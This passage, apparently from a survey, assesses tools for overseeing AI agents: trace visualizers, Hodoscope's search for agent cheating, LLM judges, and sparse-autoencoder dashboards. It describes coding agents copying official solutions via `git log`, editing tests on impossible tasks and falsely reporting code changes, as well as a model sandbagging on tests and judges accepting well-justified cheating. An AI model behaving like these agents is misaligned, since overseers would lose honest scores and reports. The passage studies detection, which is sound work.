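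With so few people, small decisions about the data can also affect the result. Zhao and colleagues dropped one answer because an interruption had stretched it to 833 seconds, excluded a question that turned out to have no correct answer, and widened the accepted answers for two others. Each decision is sensible, but they made some of them after seeing the data, and a change of sign in one person's result would be enough to raise p from 2/256 to 6/256. The experiment also used only four transcripts, and the test treats them as fixed, so it can't show that the advantage would hold for others.

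A larger experiment had a similar result. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow diagram, with an icon for each action and failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten transcript extracts. They saw five extracts as diagrams and five as the agent's log, and the questionnaire had two versions, so that each extract appeared as a diagram in one and as a log in the other. Participants got 95% of the questions right with the diagrams, taking 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with the logs, taking 99.7 seconds.

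Some of these questions were about where a run went wrong and why, which is closer to an auditor's work than looking up a file name. But a reader who is asked about an error already knows there is one. The red marks help most when the fault is an action that failed. The coding agent in the Hodoscope example used `git log` to get at the official solution, and the command worked, so a diagram like this would not mark it in red.

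### Questions a script could answer

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports the largest difference between interfaces, but its experiment was also the smallest, with five participants. It presents a tool that turns a coding agent's transcript into a graph, in which repeated actions share one node and colours distinguish phases of the work, such as finding the bug, changing the code and checking the result. Participants searched sets of 25 transcripts with the graph and with a command-line viewer, and had ten minutes for five tasks in each condition. They gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with the graph and 2 out of 25 with the command-line viewer. Three people finished all five tasks with the graph, in between five and eight minutes, and nobody finished with the command-line viewer.

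Each task was to find a transcript with a certain property, and most of these properties are counts or lengths.

| Property to find | What a script would do |
|---|---|
| One command repeated at least 20 times | Count identical commands |
| At least two loops, each repeating the same command and parameters three or more times | Look for repeated identical commands |
| A thought longer than 700 characters, other than at submission | Measure the length of each thought |
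| A tool result longer than 20,000 characters | Measure the length of each result |
| A thought that continues across consecutive steps | Compare neighbouring thoughts, perhaps with a language model to judge continuity |

A programmer could answer the first four with a few lines of code, for all 25 transcripts at once and without missing any. The software already does some of the same computation, since it merges repeated commands before drawing the graph and sizes each arrowhead by the length of a thought. Participants were therefore partly reading off results it had already computed.

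The command-line viewer was also a very weak baseline. In the collection that Jyu and colleagues released, transcripts from the same agent and model family average 92,314 lines. If the test transcripts were about as long, each set of 25 had more than two million lines, too many to scroll through in ten minutes. Comparing the visualization with a search box or a script would show what the visualization itself adds. It might help quite a lot with questions that are hard to put into code, such as whether the agent kept returning to the same idea without making progress.

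Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had already practised the five types of task when they opened the graph. Ten minutes of practice may explain some of the jump from 2 to 21, but probably not all of it. With only five people, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05 even if all of them improve, as the table of sign patterns shows. Treating the 25 answers as independent would give a tiny p-value, but would be a mistake because each person's five answers depend on the same skill and the same ten minutes of practice. Jyu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mention the fixed order, the small sample and the possibility that the tasks favour visual search.

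Having half of the participants start with the other interface takes no extra effort and balances out practice on average. It works less well when what people learn on one interface affects how they use the other. The study of *VizTA* (2025), a chat-based tool for reading statistical charts, used two separate groups of 12 because the researchers expected a lot of learning. Separate groups avoid order effects but need more people, because differences in skill between participants no longer cancel out. The red-teaming study in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) had a good reason to use a fixed order. Its 11 practitioners first reworked prompts for about ten minutes without the tool, so that the study could record their own strategies before the software influenced them.

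Small samples are usually due to cost, and sometimes to a miscalculation. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a two-hour experiment with eight students. An initial power analysis, which calculates how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, gave a figure of five. The researchers later found that this was wrong and that they had needed more than eight.

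### Finding faults that someone has hidden

To learn how much an auditor misses, researchers need transcripts with known faults. *AgentStepper* (2026) comes close to this. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates looked for two bugs in the software that runs coding agents, one bug per transcript. Half used the ordinary log files, and half used a debugger that lays out the run as a conversation, summarizes each event in one sentence and shows every code change. The researchers excluded one debugger user who already knew the agents involved. The log readers found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, and the remaining debugger users found it in 6 of 10.

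*AgentStepper* reports a significant difference for each bug, but an exact calculation does not support this. For each bug, one of six log readers and three of five debugger users succeeded. If the same four people would have succeeded with either interface, the chance that at most one of them would be assigned to the logs is 65/330, or about 20%. The result is promising, but it could be due to chance in who was assigned to each interface.

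Why the debugger helped may be more informative than the score. In one transcript, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't. The debugger records the state of the code after every step, so its users could see that the change was missing. Auditors face the same problem when an agent's account of its work is false. The debugger helped here by putting independent evidence beside the account, and a plain list of code changes might have been enough.

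The participants also answered 14 questions about what a third agent had done. Median scores were similar, at 67% with the debugger and 64% with the logs, but debugger users reported significantly less effort on this task and rated their performance significantly higher.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) introduces AGDebugger, a tool for debugging teams of AI agents, and shows a similar gap between preference and results. Six people described the errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a reduced version that lacked the overview picture and the ability to rewind the agents and edit their messages. The descriptions were equally good with both versions, yet five of the six people preferred the full tool. Participants spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything, so the extra functions had little time to help.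 In a second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and tried to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded, but without a comparison group it's unclear whether that is a good result.

Other recent comparisons with raw logs rely on opinion. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave a graph of an agent's work an average of 4.43 for interpretability and the raw material 2.51 for usability, but these ratings measure different things. *TraceView* (2026) surveyed five researchers for design feedback, including whether the tool seemed more efficient than logs.

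Counting the faults that people report is better than asking their opinion, provided someone checks the reports. In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers diagnosed one failed run with an ordinary log and another with a display that summarizes the run at several levels of detail, with 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the display and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence in the diagnosis was 4.50 out of 5 with the display and 3.42 with the log. But the study had no list of true failures to check the reports against, so the extra reports could be real failures, false alarms or a mixture.

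*DiLLS* offers agreement between participants as supporting evidence. Three people examined each run in each condition, and all three reported the same failure in 58% of cases with the display and 20% with the log. Agreement would rise if the display helped participants see the true failure, but also if they all repeated the same summary written by a language model. The display also includes the agents' own assessments of whether they were making progress. One participant noticed that the agents had counted a step as progress when it achieved nothing new, but the experiment did not measure how often participants caught such errors.

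### The same number of errors and more confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete comparison, covering real problems caught, false alarms, time and confidence in one experiment. Twelve employees of a large technology company checked the answers of a web-searching agent. Each person judged four answers with the plain transcript and screenshots and four with a new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the order of the interfaces was balanced.

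The new display added a checklist of what a correct answer required. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant this was unknown. Another list showed the agent's assumptions, for example that someone asking the price of museum memberships didn't want to bring guests. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text or screenshot.

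Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the plain transcript (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the new display (77.1%). Readers can use the published averages for each combination of answer and verdict to work out where the difference came from.

| Measure | Plain transcript | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
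| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the plain transcript. Accuracy was higher with the display only because people raised two fewer false alarms. They also caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the display, though the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero.

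The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the plain transcript, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure when it was wrong, so their doubt was a partial sign of error. With the new display, they were about as sure of the wrong answers as of the right ones. This result rests on only 11 missed errors in each condition, and the uncertainty range for the increase in confidence runs from almost nothing to very large. Still, it is direct evidence that a display can raise people's confidence without helping them find more errors.

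The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand to imitate the output of an automatic system, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed in the transcript that it had met a requirement. Users who trusted such a tick were relying on the agent's own account, presented more convincingly. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task, which may have evened out accuracy between the two interfaces.

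An earlier round of the same research tested three designs on 12 people. They caught about 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist. Each design had its own set of questions, so the differences may reflect the questions as much as the designs. People who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. This fits with the better results for VibeTrace's diagrams. A flow diagram makes it easy to see that a step failed or is out of place, but an agent can still misread a price in a plausible sequence of steps.

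None of these experiments measured what share of a known set of serious safety problems people found. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues knew the total number of errors, but the errors were wrong answers to everyday questions. The hidden faults in *AgentStepper* were software bugs. Researchers could plant harmful actions in transcripts in the same way and measure how people respond, using *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) as a model. In its programming tasks, an agent's work contains no defect, an obvious one or a silent one. The researchers record separately how thorough and confident people feel, what they do to check the work, and whether they find and deal with the defect. An interface could improve the first two measures without helping people find or deal with more defects.

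### Whether the picture or the language model helped

Many of the new displays combine a picture with text or labels from a language model, and most of the experiments test the two together. The evidence that layout helps by itself comes mainly from AgentGUI and VibeTrace. Both draw recorded actions, and neither scored comparison depended on summaries from a language model. The displays changed how people could scan the transcript, and people answered faster and more accurately. Graphectory Viewer also labels actions with fixed rules instead of a model, but its tasks don't show how much of the gain came from the graph and how much from the counting behind it.

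*DiLLS* and *AgentStepper* both gave users a new arrangement and new summaries together, while the comparison groups had neither, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the results. A third condition with the same summaries in a plain list would have separated the two effects with little extra work.

*Vipera* varied the scene graph and the language model's suggestions separately, and the suggestions had the clearer effect. They lowered mental demand and led people to try more prompts, while the effects of the scene graph differed from person to person. Amplio's red-teamers similarly preferred plain language-model prompting to the methods that used embeddings. The separation in *Vipera* is incomplete, however, because a language model also drafts the scene graph and supplies the labels in its charts. People who used the graph without the suggestions still saw a model's description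 of the images, with any labelling errors and omissions it contained.

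## Measured search effort on maps of agent behaviour

An easier alternative to experiments with people is to count the items a reviewer would have to read. Researchers take a collection in which they already know the bad items, have the software rank all the items for reading, and record the position of the first bad one. This position, called the rank to the first confirmed problem, is quick to compute, so they can repeat the measurement many times. But they have to assume that a reviewer starts at the top, reads every item and recognizes a problem on sight.

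Zhong and colleagues evaluated Hodoscope this way. They want to find misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, whereas tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout search for behaviour the user already has in mind.

### From transcripts to a reading order

Hodoscope first splits each transcript into actions, each one tool call and its result. A language model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. Its instructions are to leave out the names of files and libraries and to describe a failed action as a failure. Zhong and colleagues refined these instructions on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating.

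An embedding model and t-SNE then turn the summaries into dots on a map, and the software estimates how densely each group's dots fill each part of it. A group might be all the actions of one model, or one model's actions on one kind of task. The software places a small bell-shaped hill on every dot, adds up the hills for each group and divides by the group's number of dots, so that a group doesn't look denser just because it is larger. For the group under examination, the gap at a point p on the map is

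Δ(p) = f(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) ÷ (K − 1),

where f(p) is the group's own density at p and K is the number of groups. The map is red where the gap is positive and blue where it is negative.

A reviewer can explore the coloured map freely or follow a ranked list. The list starts with the action that has the largest gap. To fill each later place, the software scores every remaining action i and takes the highest:

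score(i) = w(Δ) × distance from i to the nearest action already on the list.

The weight w is a rescaled gap. It rises from 0.1 for a gap of zero to 1 for the largest gap, and falls from 0.1 to 0 for negative gaps. The distance keeps near-copies of the first action from filling the list.

Here is an invented example with three groups and four actions.

| Action | Density in the examined group | Average density in the other two | Gap | Weight |
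|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads old versions of the code | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| B: also reads old versions | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| C: writes a long help file | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| D: runs the tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A heads the list. B has almost the same weight but lies only 0.1 away from A, so it scores 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.09. C is 2 away and scores 0.40 × 2 = 0.80. D is 3 away and scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, so C comes second. If D is 2 away from C, its score then drops to 0.20, which is still higher than B's. D, the harmless test run, therefore comes before B, although B is about as suspicious as A. The list is good at showing one example of each pattern, but it doesn't collect all the examples.

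### The first problem in three collections

Zhong and colleagues measured ranks in three collections of transcripts from coding agents. The problem in Commit0 and the iQuest collection was that agents could look up the official solution in the project's history. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. The researchers used a fixed text-matching rule to identify bad actions.

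| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group examined | MiniMax-M2.5 | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | iQuest-Coder-V1 |
| Compared with | 14 other models | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 4 other models |
| Actions in the examined group | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Actions that match the rule | 163 (17.3%) | 297 (1.1%) | 132 (3.3%) |
| Average rank of first hit, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
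| Average rank of first hit, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Random rank ÷ Hodoscope rank | 6 | 23 | 10 |

Each rank is an average over ten runs, and each run used a random half of the actions and a newly computed map. The claim that Hodoscope reduces review effort by a factor of 6 to 23 comes from the last row.

The size of the saving depends heavily on how common the problem is. If k of n actions are bad and a reviewer reads in random order, the expected position of the first bad one is

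(n + 1) ÷ (k + 1).

For Commit0 this is 941 ÷ 164, or about 6. The formula gives 89 for ImpossibleBench and 30 for iQuest, close to the measured 91 and 29. No method can do better than rank 1, so no tool could have achieved more than a factor of 6 on Commit0. The same tool would show a larger factor on a rarer problem, provided it still found the problem. A reviewer examines about 5 fewer actions on Commit0, 26 fewer on iQuest and 87 fewer on ImpossibleBench.

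Counting text instead of actions changes the range of savings, because some actions are much longer than others. With Hodoscope, a reviewer reads less text before finding the first problem than with random picks, by a factor of about 4 on Commit0, 8 on iQuest and 50 on ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues stress that a reviewer using Hodoscope finds the first problem after reading less than 5% of the length of an average transcript. However, their figures imply that random picks also require less than one transcript's worth of text on Commit0 (about 9%) and iQuest (36%). On ImpossibleBench, random picks require about two and a half transcripts' worth.

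The gain is also smaller beyond the first hit. Among the first 20 actions on the list, an average of 5.6 were bad on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on iQuest, compared with 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 in random order. Zhong and colleagues point out that the list is designed to move away from a pattern once it has shown an example. That is sensible for discovery, but an auditor who wants to know how often the agent cheated needs another method, such as a text search for the pattern.

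Random order is also a weak baseline. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends choosing transcripts strategically, for example by reading successful runs that have suspiciously few steps, because the model may have taken a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues did not test a reading order based on such clues.

### The discovery in Commit0

Commit0 gives an agent a real software project with most of the code removed and asks it to write the missing parts. Its creators left the project's history in place, so an agent could run `git log`, find the original code and copy it. When Zhong and colleagues mapped the actions of all the available models, a cluster of these commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. They opened a few of the dots in that cluster and saw what the agent was doing.

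Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports that OpenHands, the project that had run the tests, then removed the agents' access to the history and ran five models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
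| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

This discovery is the best evidence that Hodoscope can help with real work. The people who ran the benchmark hadn't known about the flaw, which had inflated a published score, and they fixed it. Once MiniMax-M2.5 had to write the code itself, it lost more than half of its score and took almost four times as long.

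The evidence about the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others solved two fewer, which could be ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the fix, which would be surprising if it had been saving time by copying.

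A reviewer might have found the flaw without a map. MiniMax-M2.5 finished in less than half the time of any other model in the table, which is a reason to open its transcripts. In September 2025, developers had reported the same trick on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, so anyone who remembered that could have searched the Commit0 transcripts for `git log`. Apparently nobody did, and the map made that search unnecessary.

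### What each step contributed

Zhong and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Hodoscope one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives the average rank of the first hit and, where they report it, the standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Densest areas first, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
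| Spread evenly over the map, ignoring density | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| No summaries, raw text embedded directly | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Older, cheaper models for summaries and embeddings | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

Comparing groups is the tool's central idea, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On Commit0 and iQuest, a reviewer who started with the examined model's densest areas would have found the problem just as fast or one action later, because the agents looked up the history so often that these lookups formed their own dense cluster.

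ImpossibleBench also offered a cleaner comparison than auditors usually have, because the same model worked on two versions of similar tasks and only one version required cheating to pass. The gap between groups is smaller when auditors compare two models that cheat in similar ways.

Spreading attention evenly over the map did worse than random reading. Zhong and colleagues mention this for two collections, but the averages in their table show it for all three. The standard deviations are large, so the size of the disadvantage is uncertain. A likely reason is that evenly spaced picks reach a cluster in proportion to its area, which is small when the cluster is tight, whereas random picks reach it in proportion to its number of actions. An auditor who tries to be thorough by opening a few dots in every part of the map may therefore do worse than one who picks at random.

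The summaries mattered most on iQuest. Without them, the first hit came at rank 31, about the same as in random order, so the whole advantage there depended on the language model's summaries. Model quality mattered much less. GPT-4o mini and an embedding model from 2024 did nearly as well as the newer models. Both are older than the Commit0 benchmark, so they can't have learned about its flaw in training.

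HDBSCAN ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. Zhong and colleagues gave it the best setting for each collection, which they could choose only because they knew the answers, and it still did worse than Hodoscope on every collection. HDBSCAN can't distinguish an odd one-off action from a pattern that one group repeats many times.

None of these tests measures what a person gains from seeing the map. The ranked list uses positions on the map, including any distortion that t-SNE introduces, but a reviewer could read the list in a plain table. Zhong and colleagues don't report a ranking computed directly from the 3,072 numbers in each embedding, so it is unknown whether reducing them to map positions made the ranking better or worse.

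### A rule in place of a reader

The text-matching rules count a hit as soon as a bad action appears on the list. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is cautious, because a rule misses subtler cheating that a person might notice earlier. But the rules can also count hits too readily. On iQuest, any use of `git log` or `git show` counts, though programmers use both commands for innocent reasons. A person who sees one such command may well pass over it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it described the action as routine.

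The choice of problems also favours the tool. Zhong and colleagues had already seen all three on the map. The test could not include a problem that the map failed to reveal, because nobody would have written a rule for it.

Software engineers have tested a similar measure on people. Some debugging tools rank the lines of a program by how likely they are to contain a fault, and researchers used to judge such tools by the rank of the faulty line. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave students a ranked list and recorded how they used it. The students skipped around the list, changing direction about ten times each. Ten of them clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped there. The other nine kept using the list for another ten minutes on average, so they evidently hadn't recognized the fault on sight.

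Parnin and Orso also tested ten more students and changed the faults' ranks for five of them. Moving one fault from rank 83 to rank 16 did not make the students faster, and moving another from 7 to 35 did not make them significantly slower. But with five people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, repeated the test with 36 professional programmers and 16 real bugs. Programmers took an average of 11 minutes to fix a bug when the faulty line was among the first five on the list, 16 minutes when it was between sixth and tenth, and 26 minutes without a list. They fixed 98%, 94% and 77% of the bugs respectively. Of the 24 people with a list, 18 read the first five lines in order, but only eight reached the sixth before jumping around or giving up on the list.

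Rank therefore seems to matter mainly near the top. Hodoscope's average ranks of 1, 4 and 3 are all within the first five, so a reviewer would probably reach the bad action. The programmers had an easier job, though, because they knew from a failing test that a fault existed and could run the program to check each suspicion. An auditor has to decide whether a successful command was legitimate, and often can't rerun anything.

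Hodoscope's developers did the case-study reviews themselves and report that each discovery took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. They knew the tool better than any auditor would, and two of the three had helped create ImpossibleBench and had already studied how models cheat on it. A study with outside reviewers could record whether they notice the first bad action and how many harmless ones they report.

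A test of search effort should include a collection with nothing wrong in it. Every collection in this test contained a problem, so every search could end by finding one. A reviewer who examines a well-behaved model never reaches a first hit, so the rank of the first hit can't help them decide when to stop reading or how sure to be that the model is safe.

### Behaviour the ranking can miss

A fault that all groups share gets a weight of only 0.1, and a fault that only some groups share also becomes less visible. In Commit0, for example, the software subtracts the average of 14 other models. If half of them had looked up the old code as often as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the gap at that cluster would have been half as large.

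Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. For a safety auditor, one agent that deletes a backup may matter more than a hundred that peek at old code. An isolated dot could still come up early in a search because it is far from the others, but the experiments didn't test this. The rarest problem they included made up 1.1% of the actions, or nearly 300.

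Splitting transcripts into separate actions probably also hides some problems. An agent might read a confidential file in one step and send an ordinary-looking message in another, where the two steps are harmful only in combination. A reviewer can open any dot and read the steps before and after it, but first needs a reason to open that dot.

### Passing discoveries on to a judge

Zhong and colleagues turned to human reviewers partly because LLM judges often accepted an agent's cheating if the agent gave a sophisticated justification, as they write in their post announcing the tool, *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026). In the `git log` example, by contrast, the judge failed only because it had no description of the exploit. This suggests a division of labour in which people discover a new kind of cheating on the map and a judge then searches for it everywhere.

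To test this, the researchers picked six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to a judge's instructions, which already said that modifying tests is never acceptable. They measured the judges by AUC and detection rate. The AUC is the chance that a judge gives a cheating transcript a higher suspicion score than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate is the share of cheating transcripts a judge catches when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones.

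| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Detection rate without | Detection rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weak judges a little but made the best one, GPT-5.4 mini, worse. It missed 14% of the cheating transcripts without the examples and 42% with them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples made it focus on particular tricks at the expense of its own broader reasoning. They tried only one set of six examples, so another set might have done better. But a team that adds its discoveries to a judge's instructions should test the judge again before relying on it.

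The experiment may also have used examples of the wrong kind of cheating. The stronger judges already recognized most of it, so they had little to learn. The history trick, which a strong judge had missed, would probably have been a better test.

### Categories instead of a map

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that organizes the same kind of records into a tree of named categories, without a map or a ranking by group. It sorts the steps of many transcripts, shows each category's size, and lets users read the steps inside. Users and their coding agents can also search the full text with database queries.

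Taxi is cheaper to run on large collections. Hodoscope calls a language model once for every action, which cost about $35 for 11,855 actions and would cost roughly $3,000 for a million. Taxi can build its categories from embeddings of the original text or from text patterns, and needs a language model only to name the categories or help design them. Categories built from embeddings may be less useful, however. In Dar's demonstration, they followed the subject of the code rather than what the agent was doing, a problem that Hodoscope's summaries address. Text patterns separated the behaviours better, but a person or an agent has to design them.

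The evidence for Taxi consists of examples. Dar lists five problems that users found in their own systems. In one case, a category of similar steps showed that an agent kept investigating things outside the user's limits. In another, a faulty search tool kept returning no results, and the agents worked around it so well that no single run looked broken. Dar doesn't say how many categories people opened or how many false leads they followed before they found these problems, and doesn't compare Taxi with any other method, such as random reading.

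The demonstration does include a problem that Hodoscope's comparison of groups would tend to hide. Four agents judged the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code, and all four were wrong about 574 of them. Dar calculates that they would have agreed on a wrong answer only about 120 times if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the shared errors came from one software project, where the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Dar found this with database queries and the benchmark's answer key, not by browsing the categories.

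## Tools that display a model's internal activations

Hodoscope and Taxi organize what agents wrote and did. Other tools show auditors the model's activations from when it was writing, which may reveal something the text doesn't. Activations are unlabelled numbers, so software first has to turn them into something a person can read.

### From activations to features

The usual method is a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Amplio applied to embeddings. It describes each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large, fixed collection. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained one on the activations of a model that sorts news articles by topic. The model computes 768 numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, but only eight can be active on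 a token.

The network works in two steps. It first calculates how strongly each feature is active:

strength of feature i = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Here x is the activation, and wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers the network has learned for that feature. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The network then rebuilds the activation:

rebuilt activation = sum of (strength × direction of the feature) + a constant.

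Developers train it to keep the rebuilt activation close to the original while using few features.

In an invented example, the activation has only two numbers, (3, 1). Feature A has weights (1, 0) and b = −1, so its strength is 3 − 1 = 2. Feature B has weights (0, 1) and b = −1, so its strength is 1 − 1 = 0, and only A is active. If A's direction is (1.4, 0.4) and the constant is zero, the rebuilt activation is (2.8, 0.8). The missing (0.2, 0.2) belongs to no feature, so a display of features can't show it.

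Nobody specifies what a network's features should mean, so they still need labels, and there is no list of correct labels to check against. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of this research, describes how the AI company Anthropic produces them. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

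### Dashboards and graphs

A feature dashboard is a page about one feature. In SAEfarer, Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, the dashboard shows snippets of the texts on which the feature was most active, with a coloured line under each token to mark the activation strength. A histogram shows how often each strength occurs, and another plot relates the strength to the model's predictions. The user can also type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

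Neuronpedia is a public website with dashboards for many models. It shows the machine-written label and its score beside the example texts, and users can search the labels. But a typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Neuronpedia gives little guidance on which ones to inspect. Monitor, an interface from the research organization Transluce, instead starts from a conversation and lists the concepts active inside the model at that point.

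An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes its nodes as the prompt's tokens, the features active at particular layers and positions, and the candidate next tokens. Each arrow's weight shows how much one node contributes to another. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", an auditor might follow a thick arrow from "Colosseum" to a feature labelled "Rome", and another from that feature to the output "Rome".

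Neuronpedia displays such graphs for selected models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a similar interface in which the user can open a feature to read its top examples, group features into clusters, and change a cluster to see the effect on the output. Each graph applies to only one prompt. It also comes from a modified model, because the software first replaces parts of the original with more readable components that imitate them (*WASD*, 2026). An arrow that correctly describes the modified model can therefore be wrong about the model under audit.

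Changing a model's activations directly tests whether they affect its answer, which a list of texts that activate a feature can't do. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid of activations onto another's. Dragging a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto one about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", which shows that this activation is enough to change the answer.

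### One audit question on a dashboard

An auditor may need to know whether a model is sandbagging, which means getting test questions wrong on purpose. A model that hides a dangerous ability this way may be released with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this question using a model called Cedar, which they already knew was sandbagging.

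The auditor runs Cedar on the tests and on ordinary chat prompts, and compares the features active in each. Feature 17006 is much more active on the tests. Its label is "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", so it looks worth investigating. On the dashboard, the auditor reads the example texts to see whether they contain admissions of error or only polite hedging. The auditor might then type in a confident wrong answer and an honest mistake to see which activates the feature.

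Feature 17006 is a weaker lead than it looks. It was not among the most active features, so the auditor would have had to search for it. On ordinary chat, it was less active in Cedar than in the original model Cedar was made from. On the tests, it was more active in Cedar only after the researchers shifted Cedar's values to cancel out that difference. Its strength was also only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. An outside auditor may not have the original model for comparison.

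The same method can produce a false alarm. When Taylor and colleagues ran the unmodified model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the tests, its most active feature had a label about explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, though the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor who saw that label while examining a suspect model might well have taken it as evidence of sandbagging. The researchers still disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders would have been. They suggest suppressing or strengthening suspicious features and checking whether the test scores change, which would be better evidence than the label.

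### What the top examples leave out

Dashboards usually show the texts on which a feature is most active, because those are the easiest to interpret. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that such texts can mislead, before sparse autoencoders became popular. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model, differed between datasets. In a collection of Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they began with dates, and in a collection of novels they described people pulling objects out of bags and pockets. Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear but wrong account of the neuron.

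Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons (20 of 25), 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space (27 of 33), and 14% of sets chosen at random (4 of 29). A clear pattern in the ten sentences that activate a direction most is therefore no evidence that the direction has a special role in the model.

BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along a direction will probably share a pattern even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Each collection of texts has its own region of the space, so the pattern can differ between collections. In the same way, the ten northernmost towns in a country probably lie close together and share a dialect, though north has nothing to do with dialect. The ten northernmost towns in another country will share a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues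 therefore recommend checking an interpretation on several collections.

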